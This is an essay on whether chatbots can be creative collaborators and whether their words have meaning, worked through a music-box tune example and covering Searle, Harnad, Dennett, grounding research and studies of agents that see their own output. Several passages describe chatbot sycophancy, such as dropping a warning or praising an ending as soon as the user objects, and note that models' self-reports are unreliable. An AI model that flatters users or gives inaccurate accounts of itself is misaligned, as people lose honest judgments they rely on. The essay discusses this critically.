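Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, notes that some psychologists think doing things together helps children learn what other people believe and intend. If they are right, doing things together can't always take shared intentions of Bratman's kind, because those require children to understand this already. Butterfill leaves Bratman's account in place for adults who make plans, and describes a simpler kind of joint action based on shared goals.

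In his example, Amin and Bertram put a heavy barrel into a boat. They share this goal if:

1. the actions of each are directed at getting the barrel into the boat;
2. each can pick out the other without having to think of him as "whoever else is moving the barrel";
3. each expects the other to act towards that goal;
4. each expects the barrel to end up in the boat as a result of what they both do.

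These expectations must be able to guide what each person does, so that Amin takes one end of the barrel instead of throwing his arms around the middle. They don't have to be beliefs, and neither person has to know that they share a goal.

The chatbot arguably meets these conditions. Its replies aim at a finished tune, and when it writes "try this on the keyboard and tell me how the last bar sounds", it is relying on the maker to do the next part. However, Butterfill says a shared goal may fail to coordinate people when one of them lacks freedom. If Hendrik threatens Arch until Arch tidies away the toys, both may be working towards a tidy room, but the threat organises Arch's behaviour. Nobody threatens the chatbot, but it does nearly anything the maker asks, including dropping the tune to write a limerick. To that extent the maker's instructions organise its behaviour and the shared goal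 has very little effect, so the more obedient a chatbot is, the less joint the work becomes.

In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) imagine an even simpler case, with creatures that can track the goals of others' actions but know nothing about minds. Two of them meet at a boulder that blocks the path, and both push until they fall into a rhythm and it moves. This is a joint action in a minimal sense, since two agents' actions produced one event. The creatures can't have common knowledge, but a noise that everybody nearby must have heard, such as a loud pig's, is a good substitute. The transcript of a chat serves much the same purpose for the maker and the chatbot. On this broad definition, the two clearly act jointly if the chatbot is an agent at all, but acting jointly then implies little of what people want from a partner.

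### Creativity in the exchange

Designers often work by analogy, as when the bumps on a humpback whale's flippers gave engineers an idea for wind turbine blades. Suppose the maker asks the chatbot for things that come to an end without stopping, and it lists a tide, a yawn, a swing and a school term. The maker picks the swing and writes an ending that hangs for a moment at the top and then falls back into the opening bar. The maker hadn't thought of a swing, and the chatbot's list didn't include a use for it. Some researchers in co-creativity think one kind of creativity arises this way, unevenly, between a person and a system.

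In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) therefore wants researchers to study the interaction as well as the model and the finished work. The tune on the cylinder doesn't show who proposed what, or how each side adapted to the other. Davis's advice is sensible, but following it doesn't settle whether both sides were collaborating. A novelist who plots with the *I Ching* also goes back and forth with it, since each throw of the coins shapes the next question, but nobody thinks the coins are collaborating.

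Criteria for better and worse partners would help here, and Davis, Deshpande and colleagues, in *The Five Pillars of Enaction as a Theoretical Framework* (2024), provide some. They presented their framework at ICCC, the main conference on computational creativity. Enaction is the theory that thinking arises from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. The researchers scored 20 co-creative systems from 1 to 3 on each of its five pillars:

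- autonomy, or whether the system decides when and what to contribute;
- sense-making, or whether it uses feedback to coordinate with its partner;
- embodiment, or whether it has a real or virtual body that shapes what it does;
- emergence, or how far its contributions go beyond what its rules would let someone predict;
- experience, or whether it uses the history of the interaction.

Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba, scored highest, with 14 out of 15. It nods to the beat and looks at the musician whose turn comes next. ChatGPT scored 12, which put it among the "highly enactive" systems, and the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 8. "Experience" in this framework means a record of past interaction, not feeling. The 20 systems averaged 1.55 on it, lower than on any other pillar.

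The scores are rough. The researchers chose systems they already knew, including several of their own, and judged them from published descriptions. Adding up the pillars also gives odd results. A system gets as many points for having an icon on the screen as for remembering some of what its partner did, and Shimon scored highest although it doesn't remember earlier parts of the music. The framework also doesn't measure autonomy in the theory's original sense, a living thing's ability to sustain itself, and some enactivists think that nothing without it can mean what it says. ChatGPT's score of 12 therefore shows that it is a responsive partner by the standards of such systems, but shows little about whether it counts as a partner at all under the theory.

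### More and less joint sessions

Instead of adding up points, we can look at particular moves in the music-box session and ask what each one contributes.

When a maker asks a chatbot for three endings, it proposes the endings, but the maker has decided they are needed. The session becomes more collaborative if the chatbot points out, without being asked, that the new low ending makes the opening sound thin. Greater collaboration also requires the maker to consider such remarks instead of just typing "another one" until something sounds right.

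Objecting is harder for a chatbot. Suppose the maker wants a fast run of repeated notes, and the chatbot warns that these can make a cheap mechanism drag. If the maker replies "I think it'll be fine" and the chatbot at once agrees, the warning did little good. A good partner would stand by the warning until it heard a reason to drop it. Strasser and Wilby quote Daniel Dennett on Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dennett thought Watson would become a colleague rather than merely a tool once it could take full part in the human practice of giving and evaluating reasons. Chatbots now take part in much of this practice, though they often give in too soon.

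If a chatbot's written notes include "dislikes fast repeated notes", this makes the work more joint only if the chatbot applies the preference to a passage where the maker has forgotten it. Similarly, a chatbot that responds to "the ending is limp" by writing a whole new tune has reacted to the complaint without using it as a reason for a particular revision. The maker can test this by giving a different reason for disliking the same ending, such as that it is too sad, and seeing whether the chatbot changes something else.

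None of these moves requires the chatbot to feel anything. Most don't require it to perceive the work either, although objecting to a squeak does. The maker can use these moves to compare two sessions, or two chatbots, without first deciding what a chatbot is.

### Whether degrees explain anything

Critics can say that "partly a collaborator" just renames the disagreement. Strasser acknowledges part of this problem, pointing out that adding a third category between tools and social partners replaces one unclear border with two. She prefers a scale that runs from mere tool use, through social interactions with machines, animals and infants, to those between adults.

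It is hard to see, however, what this scale measures. If it measures moves like those in the music-box session, such as suggesting a bar of music, a chatbot should rank well above a dog or an infant. If it measures caring about the other party, the chatbot may belong at the bottom with the printer. People who disagreed about whether the chatbot was a collaborator will disagree in the same way about where it belongs on the scale. *The Quasi-Other as a Sobject*, a comment on the language people use for robots, makes a related objection to the word "quasi", which describes the machine only by comparing it with a human.

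The objection works against the idea of a single scale of collaboration, but not against the more modest claim that collaboration has several parts, each present to a greater or lesser degree. That claim does explain something, since it implies, for instance, that a memory feature will help a chatbot keep track of earlier decisions but will not stop it from agreeing with everything.

Some parts of collaboration may not come in degrees, though. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that meaning and accountability lie entirely on the human side of a conversation with a language model. The paper argues that this follows from what it takes to participate in a language game, Wittgenstein's term for a shared practice of using words, and not from the limits of current technology. On this view, a chatbot that was better at objecting and remembering would be more useful but no more accountable.

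Defenders of degrees can point out that accountability grows gradually in children. We expect a little of a three-year-old who breaks a promise and more of a ten-year-old. But we do this partly because we are raising someone who will one day be fully accountable, and a chatbot's maker isn't raising it. Strasser and Wilby's own comparison is with a parent and child acting together, where the one who causes a disaster isn't always the one responsible for it. That comparison works just as well if the chatbot's share of the responsibility is always zero.

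### Treating a chatbot as a teammate

Some people who make things with AI think what the system does in the work matters more than what it is. In *The Workflow as Medium*, Ackerman (2025) describes making two graphic novellas with a team of AI "colleagues" that had defined roles, while keeping the final say on ethics and creative integrity. We can call this strategic anthropomorphism, or deliberately treating software like a person because it improves the work.

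In Ackerman's best example, some of the AI teammates had the job of attacking the work, to counter sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A music-box maker could do the same by telling the chatbot to act as a grumpy clockmaker who has repaired a hundred of these boxes. The evidence is one practitioner's account of two projects, without any study of how readers responded. Ackerman still needed criticism from people, and got it by showing them concrete drafts.

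Deliberate pretence need not mislead anyone. A chess player who says that the computer "wants" her queen is predicting its next move and knows that it is a machine. But people don't always stay aware that they are pretending. Strasser mentions users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who in 2023 felt as if an update had taken away their best friend. Two-year-olds may also be too quick to assume that others are playing with them. In Carpenter's experiments, they called the adult back whether or not anyone had agreed to play together, and Carpenter suggests that they may see a shared game wherever someone plays beside them.

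The design advice from Davis and colleagues shows how this could go wrong in creative work. They recommend giving a co-creative system an on-screen character, partly because research has found that this increases users' trust in the system and confidence in its abilities. The character doesn't make the system any better at writing for a comb with 18 teeth, so the extra confidence is unjustified.

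Strasser has argued extensively that these interactions are more than tool use, but she says she doesn't want to have conversations with language models. The maker needn't avoid such conversations, but should be selective about which habits of partnership to keep. Explaining a complaint to the chatbot is worthwhile whatever the chatbot is, because the explanation changes the next ending it suggests. Keeping a weak bar out of loyalty to the chatbot that suggested it makes sense only if the chatbot would mind losing it.

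## Whether words produced without experience have meaning

Suppose the maker types out the notes of the latest version of a tune and asks what is wrong with it. The chatbot replies, "The last bar sounds unresolved." Musicians call an ending unresolved when it leaves listeners waiting for another note, as a tune in C major usually does if it stops on D. A good partner might well say this, but the chatbot processes only text and has never heard this tune or any other.

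People who doubt that the chatbot has said anything about the tune may be asking whether its sentence has a meaning, whether it is true, or whether anyone means it. Suppose a parrot has picked up "the kettle's boiling". The sentence has its ordinary English meaning when the parrot says it, and it is true if the kettle is boiling. The parrot presumably doesn't mean it, because it isn't trying to tell anybody about a kettle. An argument that settles one of these questions may leave the other two open.

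### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was replying to people who thought that a program could understand stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about restaurants. If a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, readers infer that he didn't eat it, and the programs could answer that sort of question too. Searle imagines doing a program's job by hand:

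1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching the two. He can follow the rules by looking only at the shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules for which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.
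5. Eventually he and the rules get so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Language models don't run on handwritten rules like Schank's, but Searle means his argument to cover every program. With enough paper and time, a person could do a language model's arithmetic by hand and produce the remark about the last bar in a language they couldn't read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an older case that is even closer to the music box, in which Alan Turing wrote a chess program as instructions for a person to carry out on paper. That person could produce moves such as "N-KB3" without knowing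 that chess existed. In the same way, someone could produce "G5 E5 C5 D5" without knowing that the letters stood for pitches.

Searle distinguishes original intentionality from the derived intentionality of road signs and written sentences, which depends on people interpreting them. The maker's belief about the limp ending has the original kind, because it is about the ending whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle thinks that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users, so the chatbot's sentence is about the last bar only because people who read English take it that way.

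Even if Searle is right, the maker can rely on the chatbot for a lot. His thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone who asked about the hamburger would get a good answer. His argument implies that nobody in the room is telling them anything, but it gives no reason to expect the answers to be false.

### Two replies to Searle

Critics who make the systems reply accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a system, along with the rulebook, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

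An argument by David Cole, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weakens this answer. Cole imagines people asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle or draw on his beliefs and memories. If anyone understood the Chinese, it would be a second person with a different life story, so Searle's ignorance doesn't show that nobody did. Keeling and Street similarly hold that users talk to a character and not to the machinery. But Cole's argument doesn't show that there is a second person, which would take a further argument.

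Critics who make the robot reply propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols connect with things. Searle responds that even if some of the Chinese symbols he receives came from the camera, and some that he hands out moved the robot's legs, he would not know it. On this view, sending the chatbot a recording of the maker's box would not change what the chatbot's words mean, because the recording arrives as more numbers. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, which doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor is right, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right link was.

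Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a more general doubt about relying on intuition here. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but that doesn't show that light isn't made of electromagnetic waves. A person slowly following rules may be an equally misleading model of understanding. The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought that a network that works more like the brain might.

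### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols that a system handles only by their shapes can refer to things in the world without borrowing their meaning from the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains it with Harnad's example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word leads only to more words.

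A text-only chatbot seems to have this problem with the word "unresolved". It can link the word to "tension", "cadence" and "home note", but those are also words, not sounds. Harnad thinks that symbols need a connection to the world through senses and movement. A microphone would give the chatbot only part of that connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad has also argued that a robot with the whole connection would still lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

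In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in what they send, then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so its replies seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

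Bender and Koller expected questions about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult, to expose the octopus because it would have no sensible answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never detect it. The example is therefore less useful for predicting what a model will get wrong, but it remains an argument about meaning.

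The octopus example also fits coconuts better than melodies, because the cable can't carry a coconut but can carry a melody in note names, without its sound. If the castaways exchanged melodies and comments on them, the octopus would have the notes as well as the comments, and could work out which endings the castaways called unresolved. It would still lack the experience of waiting for the last note, and would know nothing about squeaking combs.

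### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett denies that people have an original kind of intentionality that machines lack. He thinks all intentionality is derived, and that we attribute beliefs and desires to people, to animals and even to ourselves because it helps us predict behaviour. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat something as having beliefs and desires and see whether the resulting predictions are correct.

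The maker could treat the chatbot as believing that the tune lacks a proper ending. They would then expect it to suggest ending on C, to keep objecting if they only lengthen the final D, and to stop objecting once the tune ends on C. If it does all this, Dennett could say that it believes the last bar is unresolved, in the only sense in which anyone believes anything. If it praises the same ending as soon as the maker claims to like it, they would predict its replies better by expecting agreement, and would have less reason to treat the original remark as its opinion.

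This gives the maker a practical test of whether the remark is a stable judgment, but not of whether it is right. A friend can believe for twenty years that a tune ends badly and be wrong. The stance helps the maker predict what the chatbot will write next, but they still have to play the tune to judge its ending.

### Whether a model's states can be about endings

Harnad's problem might have a solution that needs neither senses nor feeling. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things. It can mean linking a representation to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an understanding that speakers share, to a body of knowledge, or to the thing it represents. They think that only the last of these, referential grounding, answers Harnad's question.

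Writing about the paper on the Brains Blog in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The internal state must carry information about something outside the system, though the chain that links the two may have many steps.
2. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

A chatbot can probably meet the first condition for the word "unresolved". Listeners heard endings that seemed to lack something and described them in textbooks, reviews and forum posts, and the model learned from those descriptions. Its connection to the sound is indirect, but people rely on indirect connections too. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only from what others have written or told us. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model depends entirely on such connections, which is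 a substantial difference from living things.

For the second condition, they mainly rely on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model into a helpful and accurate chatbot. Training that rewards true answers favours internal states that carry information about the world. This argument works well for questions whose answers people can look up, but it is less convincing for musical judgments. A person who rates a chatbot's comments on a melody may never have played it, and might reward whatever reads like good criticism. Training would then favour states that track what sounds knowledgeable.

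Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough by itself to give a model's words meaning. They cite research on models that learned only to predict moves in board games. Researchers found internal states in these models that encoded the position on the board and affected which moves the models produced. This effect matters because a state that happened to match the position, but that the model never used, would be poor evidence that the model's moves were about the board.

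A melody written in note names resembles a board game in having few symbols and strong regularities. An internal state that tracked the key and the distance from the home note would make the next note easier to predict. The board-game results make it plausible that a chatbot has such a state, but they don't show that it does. The rhyme research Holyoak describes is less relevant because it found states that stood for words the model might write next, and the question is whether any states stand for something outside the text.

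Even if a model has states that track endings, they may not match the human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' representations may be partly or wholly "alien" because models learn so differently from humans. For example, a state might track endings that writers complain about, which is nearly the same as tracking unresolved ones. But an unresolved ending can be right for a music box if the cylinder keeps turning and the opening resolves it. "The last bar sounds unresolved" would then be true, but it would be a bad reason to change the bar.

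The maker has less reason to trust a chatbot's comment about itself, such as "I chose the low C to close the phrase", than its comment about the phrase, which they can check against the notes. *Asymmetric Communication* describes an experiment in which the researcher Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about its own states changed accordingly. He found limited introspection that was highly unreliable and depended on context.

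Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that grounding doesn't amount to understanding or to having a mind. Wolfgang Stegemann's comment on the blog post, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, is therefore not much of an objection to them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks them what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

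Grounding would help the maker even if the chatbot did not understand endings. If the chatbot's states track how endings work, its remark is more than a fluent guess, and the maker can expect it to be right fairly often about endings nobody has written before. Attaching a microphone would not be enough to ground the chatbot. Searle also thinks so, but for a different reason. He thinks no extra input could make the symbols meaningful, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model could learn to use the sound, provided its training made success depend on it.

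### Words that keep their public meaning

The sentence has a meaning regardless of what is going on inside the chatbot. "Unresolved" means what musicians use it to mean, and a sentence that combines such words in the ordinary way keeps its meaning whether a friend, a parrot or a chatbot produces it. Critics of language models accept part of this. In *Large Models of What*, Birhane and McGann (2024) grant that both models and human learners draw on language that is shared, public and historical.

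Public meaning also explains how a reader can misunderstand a chatbot's sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that a photo of Turing is about Turing even if the viewer takes him for someone else. Similarly, a maker who thought "unresolved" meant "too quiet" would have misread the chatbot, which would be hard to explain if its words meant whatever the reader took them to mean. The sentence can also be true or false even if no conscious speaker produced it. For a tune in C major, the remark is probably true if the tune ends on D and probably false if it ends on C.

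Public meaning doesn't always settle what a phrase refers to. If the maker has pasted two versions into the chat and the chatbot comments on "the last bar", the phrase could refer to either version. A friend who made the comment would know which one they had in mind. The chatbot will also name one if asked, but it may be making a new choice that fits the conversation rather than reporting what its comment referred to. This usually does no harm, since the maker only needs an answer they can use.

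The word "sounds" is more misleading. When a friend writes that a bar sounds unresolved, we assume they have played it or can imagine it. The chatbot's use of the word encourages the same assumption, which is false in this case. The chatbot could have written that the tune stops on the second note of the scale, which usually leaves an ending open. That would have made the same point and shown the maker what it was based on.

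### The enactive critique

Birhane and McGann think this picture gets language wrong, because it treats a language as a finished thing that a large enough collection of text could contain. As enactivists, they regard language, like thinking, as something that living beings do. They name three features of human language that models lack:

- **Embodiment.** When words fail, people fall back on bodily experience that they share. A friend who couldn't explain the problem with the last bar would hum it.
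- **Participation.** A remark is incomplete until someone takes it up, and people continually help each other to be understood. One study that Birhane and McGann cite found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation.
- **Precariousness.** Living things have to keep themselves going and can fail, and people take social risks when they talk. A model risks nothing when it produces text.

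Birhane and McGann illustrate precariousness with "algospeak", the substitute words people invent to get past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People do this because the conversation matters to them. A chatbot can swap words on request, but Birhane and McGann doubt that it would do so out of an urgent need to keep talking about something.

Their best analogy for a conversation with a chatbot is a video game that generates new landscape whenever the player walks towards the edge. The world seems endless, but if the player goes right up to a rock, its surface blurs because there is no more detail to see. Similarly, if the maker asks why the last bar sounds unresolved, the chatbot can point to the D. But if the maker then asks whether the bar hangs like a question or like a held breath, and whether it would hang differently on a steel comb, the chatbot will keep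 producing adjectives with less and less basis for them. So the maker can rely on it more for general diagnosis than for fine distinctions, which is useful advice whether or not the rest of the critique is right.

Birhane and McGann go further and call a model's text fabrication even when it is accurate, because the same process produces the true sentences and the false ones. But a barometer also works the same way whether it is right or wrong, and people trust it to the extent that it is usually right and has a real connection with the weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute Birhane and McGann's claim that text generation has no reliable connection with the world. To defend that claim, Birhane and McGann need to show that training for accuracy cannot create such a connection.

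Some of their evidence is also old. They show ChatGPT losing track of a conversation in April 2023, and cite a study in which over 90 per cent of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes were repeats of the same 25. They conclude that a person and a model have no shared reference points to return to as they talk. But the music-box session has such reference points, since the maker can write "go back to bar 6 of the second version" and get the right notes.

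Birhane and McGann also say that a model is no more a collaborator than clay is to a sculptor exploring which shapes will hold. The comparison seems wrong even if nobody means what the chatbot writes, because the chatbot's remark gives the maker a claim and often a reason. A sculptor learns from clay only by watching it slump, and clay never produces a sentence such as "the left arm is too heavy", which the sculptor could test and find false.

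Their argument about stakes is stronger. The niece may have to live with a bad ending for years, while the chatbot loses nothing. A friend who cared about her might point out, without being asked, that the tune was too melancholy for a child. A chatbot might do the same, but only if its training happens to have made such comments likely.

### Who stands behind the sentence

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio places all the accountability in a chat on the human side, drawing partly on the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Other people can then ask for reasons, point out what follows from the assertion, and stop trusting someone whose reasons are bad. Brandom calls keeping track of all this "scorekeeping."

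Fenoglio claims that in a conversation with a language model, only the human keeps score, judging whether outputs are correct by standards that come from human practices. On this view, an output has no standing until a person takes it up. If the maker plays the last bar and rejects the chatbot's remark, the remark becomes a move that the maker has assessed and discarded. The chatbot broke no commitment even if the remark was false, because it had made none.

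On Fenoglio's account, even a model with a rich internal representation of harmony would only be a more detailed map for people to use, and a map doesn't take part in the practices that give it meaning. To take part, a model would need a position among people who can challenge it and hold it to what it says, and no evidence about its abilities could show that it has one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

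Fenoglio treats Dennett's stance as useful for prediction but thinks it is a mistake to turn it into a claim about what a machine is. Dennett could reply that the same goes for claims about people. Fenoglio can answer that people can be held to their words in ways that a predictive stance leaves out. For example, the maker can reproach a friend for a careless remark, and the friend can defend it or apologise sincerely.

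The argument is less convincing as an account of meaning. The maker doesn't decide whether a tune in C that stops on D leaves listeners waiting. Fenoglio would agree that the standard comes from how musicians use the word and how listeners respond. So the chatbot's sentence meets or fails that standard before the maker reads it, just as an unread weather forecast can be right. The sentence has no effect on the work until someone reads it, and even then nobody is committed to its truth.

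On this view, the maker should treat the chatbot's sentence like an anonymous note in a second-hand musical score. The note can be perceptive, and a player may value it for years. But nobody can ask the writer to defend it, and a player who follows it and performs badly is solely responsible.

### Which of these joint work needs

The remark about the last bar must have a meaning, or the maker would have nothing to act on, and such remarks must be true often enough to be useful. But nobody has to mean the remark, because the reason for it is in the notes, and the maker can check it by playing the bar and listening.

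Most of the theories can accept this. Searle denies that the chatbot means anything, but he assumes that its words are useful to people who understand them. Fenoglio denies that it can vouch for anything, but not that people can test its suggestions. Birhane and McGann are the exception, because they think the words have no reliable connection with the world. The maker can gather evidence on that point by counting how often the chatbot's remarks prove right at the keyboard.

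The suggestion "Try ending on C," from the same session, is neither true nor false, so the maker only needs to understand it and think it worth trying. "I'll keep to the comb's 18 notes" would be a promise from a friend, but from the chatbot it is better read as a prediction about later replies and checked against the next row of notes. "This ending always makes me a little sad" may fairly describe how the ending affects people, but if the chatbot feels nothing, it is false as a report about the chatbot.

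How much it matters that somebody means the words depends on the kind of work. Two friends writing a song about a death they both lived through will rely on remarks like "that isn't how it was", and on each other's willingness to stand by them. A model given every letter and photograph could catch a wrong date, but it could not truthfully say "I was there". Writing a tune for a music box involves far fewer remarks of this kind, so it is an easy case for a model.

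Even with plain factual remarks, whether the speaker means them matters more when the maker can't check. If a friend says, "I've listened to the whole thing twice and it's fine", the maker may order the music box without listening again, partly because the friend would be embarrassed to be wrong. A workshop that offers a refund for a bad comb also gives its customers a reason to believe it. The chatbot has neither embarrassment nor a refund to back up its remarks, so when it writes "it's fine", the maker should listen to the tune before ordering. But listening again won't tell the maker whether the ending made the friend sad, and for that they have to take the friend's word.

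## What is lost when a partner cannot see, hear or change the work

Even if the chatbot had deep feelings about music, its "it's fine" would be no more reliable, because nobody has connected it to the box. What information reaches a system and what the system can change are engineering questions. Anyone who knows how the system is built can answer them without a theory of consciousness, and can often improve its access by adding a camera or a microphone.

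### Four ways to connect a model to the work

Suppose the maker also wants a fox painted on the lid of the music box. Language models take part in this kind of work in four main set-ups:

1. A chatbot works from text alone. It gets the note names and the maker's descriptions, and the maker carries out every change.
2. A chatbot writes instructions for a separate generator and never gets the result. It describes a fox in the snow, an image generator turns the description into a picture, and only the maker sees that the fox has five legs.
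3. A multimodal model gets the result and comments on it. It may notice the fifth leg in an uploaded picture, but someone else has to remove it.
4. An agent edits the file, runs or displays it, checks the outcome and edits again. If the tune is a file, the agent can change a bar, produce the audio and examine it before the maker hears anything.

All four set-ups are in use in 2026. The big chatbots accept pictures, so people who work from text alone mostly do so because typing is easier. ChatGPT used the second set-up when it first made pictures in 2023, and people still use it when they paste a chatbot's prompt into a separate service, such as the song generator Suno. The third, uploading a photo or screenshot for comment, is now common. The fourth is routine in programming and has spread to other kinds of work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, found 230 systems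 that make documents, diagrams, music, video, 3D models or software and change the work in response to what they observe along the way.

An agent that can run its work doesn't necessarily look at it. It may run a drawing program, get no error message and stop. Several experiments below compare this kind of agent with one that sees the result.

### Judging a draft and changing it

Few people get a tune right the first time. They make a draft, notice what is wrong, fix it and listen again. If one partner can't notice what is wrong, the other has to find every problem.

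In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023), Franceschelli and Musolesi drew on Amabile's account of the creative process to argue that a creator has to test possible responses and select among them. They wrote that "no current LLM is able to self-evaluate its own responses". They conceded that a model could rank or rewrite its texts if asked, but only by guessing the most likely rewording or by following rules it had been given.

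Franceschelli and Musolesi's description of what models do is out of date. Current models criticise and discard drafts before they reply, and agents test their work without being told to. But Franceschelli and Musolesi also meant what they called creative self-awareness, and better performance doesn't show that a model has that.

There was some evidence of useful self-criticism even in 2023. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, Shanahan and Clarke (2023) used GPT-4 to draft parts of an imaginary novel about Effie, a 16th-century servant who falls asleep in a cupboard and wakes in the 21st century. In one experiment, a person acted as mentor, asking for new imagery or a different style, and the drafts got better. In another, GPT-4 continued a transcript of such a session, writing both the author's drafts and the mentor's comments, and introduced a new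 character that nothing in the prompt had suggested. However, ChatGPT kept producing phrases such as "frozen in time" although the mentor repeatedly asked for no clichés. This was a single case study, and the researchers judged sessions they had run themselves.

A novel suits a language model better than a picture or a tune does, because a novel is made of words and the model receives all of them. With a picture or a tune, the model often works from a description, and a fault may be noticeable only in the work itself.

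A partner that notices a fault must also be able to make a change of the right size. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can select little except regions in an image stored as pixels, whereas in a drawing stored as separate objects it can move one object without changing the rest. Note names give the maker the same advantage, because one note in bar 6 can change while the others stay. A music generator given a complaint about a finished recording may replace the whole piece. An agent that can edit the notes can also try twenty endings in the time the maker needs to type in one.

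### Drawing without looking

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested how well text-only models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could draw by writing short programs. The models were surprisingly good at arranging several objects in a scene, and could draw a car-shaped birthday cake. They were poor at textures, exact shapes and showing how objects rest on one another, and had trouble drawing digits.

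The researchers then gave the model back its own code, told it that the code did not represent the subject accurately, and asked how it could do better. Over 20 rounds the pictures improved so much that GPT-3.5 nearly caught up with GPT-4. The result also beat the best of 20 separate attempts, so the improvement wasn't just luck from having many tries. But the model didn't have to notice any fault, because the researchers told it every time that there was one.

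The models did less well in a second test, in which people drew objects and scenes on a screen and the researchers turned the drawings into code. Asked to choose the right label from five, GPT-4 correctly labelled 23 per cent of the objects and 21 per cent of the scenes, when guessing would give 20 per cent. So the models could draw things that they couldn't recognise in somebody else's code. The failures involved unusual depictions, and the test doesn't show how well a model would recognise its own drawings. Still, a partner with this weakness is a poor judge of whether a drawing has come out right.

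*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) attributes some of the errors in model-written drawings to training, in which models "are never shown how their outputs look". The researchers trained a model on pictures of its own output. Others have tested letting an existing model see its output as it works.

Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, asked GPT-6 Astra to draw 200 subjects by writing code. In one condition it learned only whether its code had run, and in the other it also received the picture after each round. An automated judge scored every picture against a checklist, which included whether the right objects were there, in the right number and place. The agent passed 83.0 per cent of the checks without the pictures and 85.6 per cent with them. Quadrupling the budget raised the score with pictures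 only to 86.8 per cent, and judges comparing whole pictures had no real preference for the longer runs.

The gap of 2.6 points is small, but it may understate how much seeing the picture helps. The checklist covers what is in a picture more than how good it looks, and much of the content is already specified in the code. An agent that has written coordinates for four chairs can tell there are four without seeing them. Looking might matter more for light, skin or the grain of wood, which were the agent's weak points even when it could see. Against an older image generator, GPT-image-1, the sighted agent won 92 per cent of comparisons on designs and diagrams but only 6 per cent on people and other organic subjects.

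GPT-6 Astra can also process images, but it could not see its work here. In another experiment, the researchers asked it for the colour of a single point in the *Mona Lisa* in each of thousands of separate conversations, then combined the answers into an image. The image had a pale oval face, dark hair and a dark torso in the right places, but the features were blurred. A model that can do this has a lot to draw on when it can't see its own canvas. Sharma's text-only models are therefore better evidence of what can be learned from text, and Zhou's agent is better evidence of what a capable multimodal model loses when it isn't shown the picture.

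Current models also answer some questions better from text than from an image. Zhou and colleagues had an agent redraw 200 photographs and other images as code, then answer questions about them. It was right 74 per cent of the time from the original images, 69 per cent from the code and 65 per cent from pictures rendered from that code. In one example, the agent counted three buttons in a photograph of clothing but four, the correct number, in the code.

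### Web pages that move

An agent that can watch its work should have an advantage in animation, since it is hard to tell from code whether a movement feels too quick. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models videos of 124 real web pages and asked them to rebuild the pages, including the movement. They ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with and without a tool that recorded a video of the page it had built. With the tool, Codex's scores for movement rose by 4.0 to 7.0 per cent, while its scores for static appearance hardly changed.

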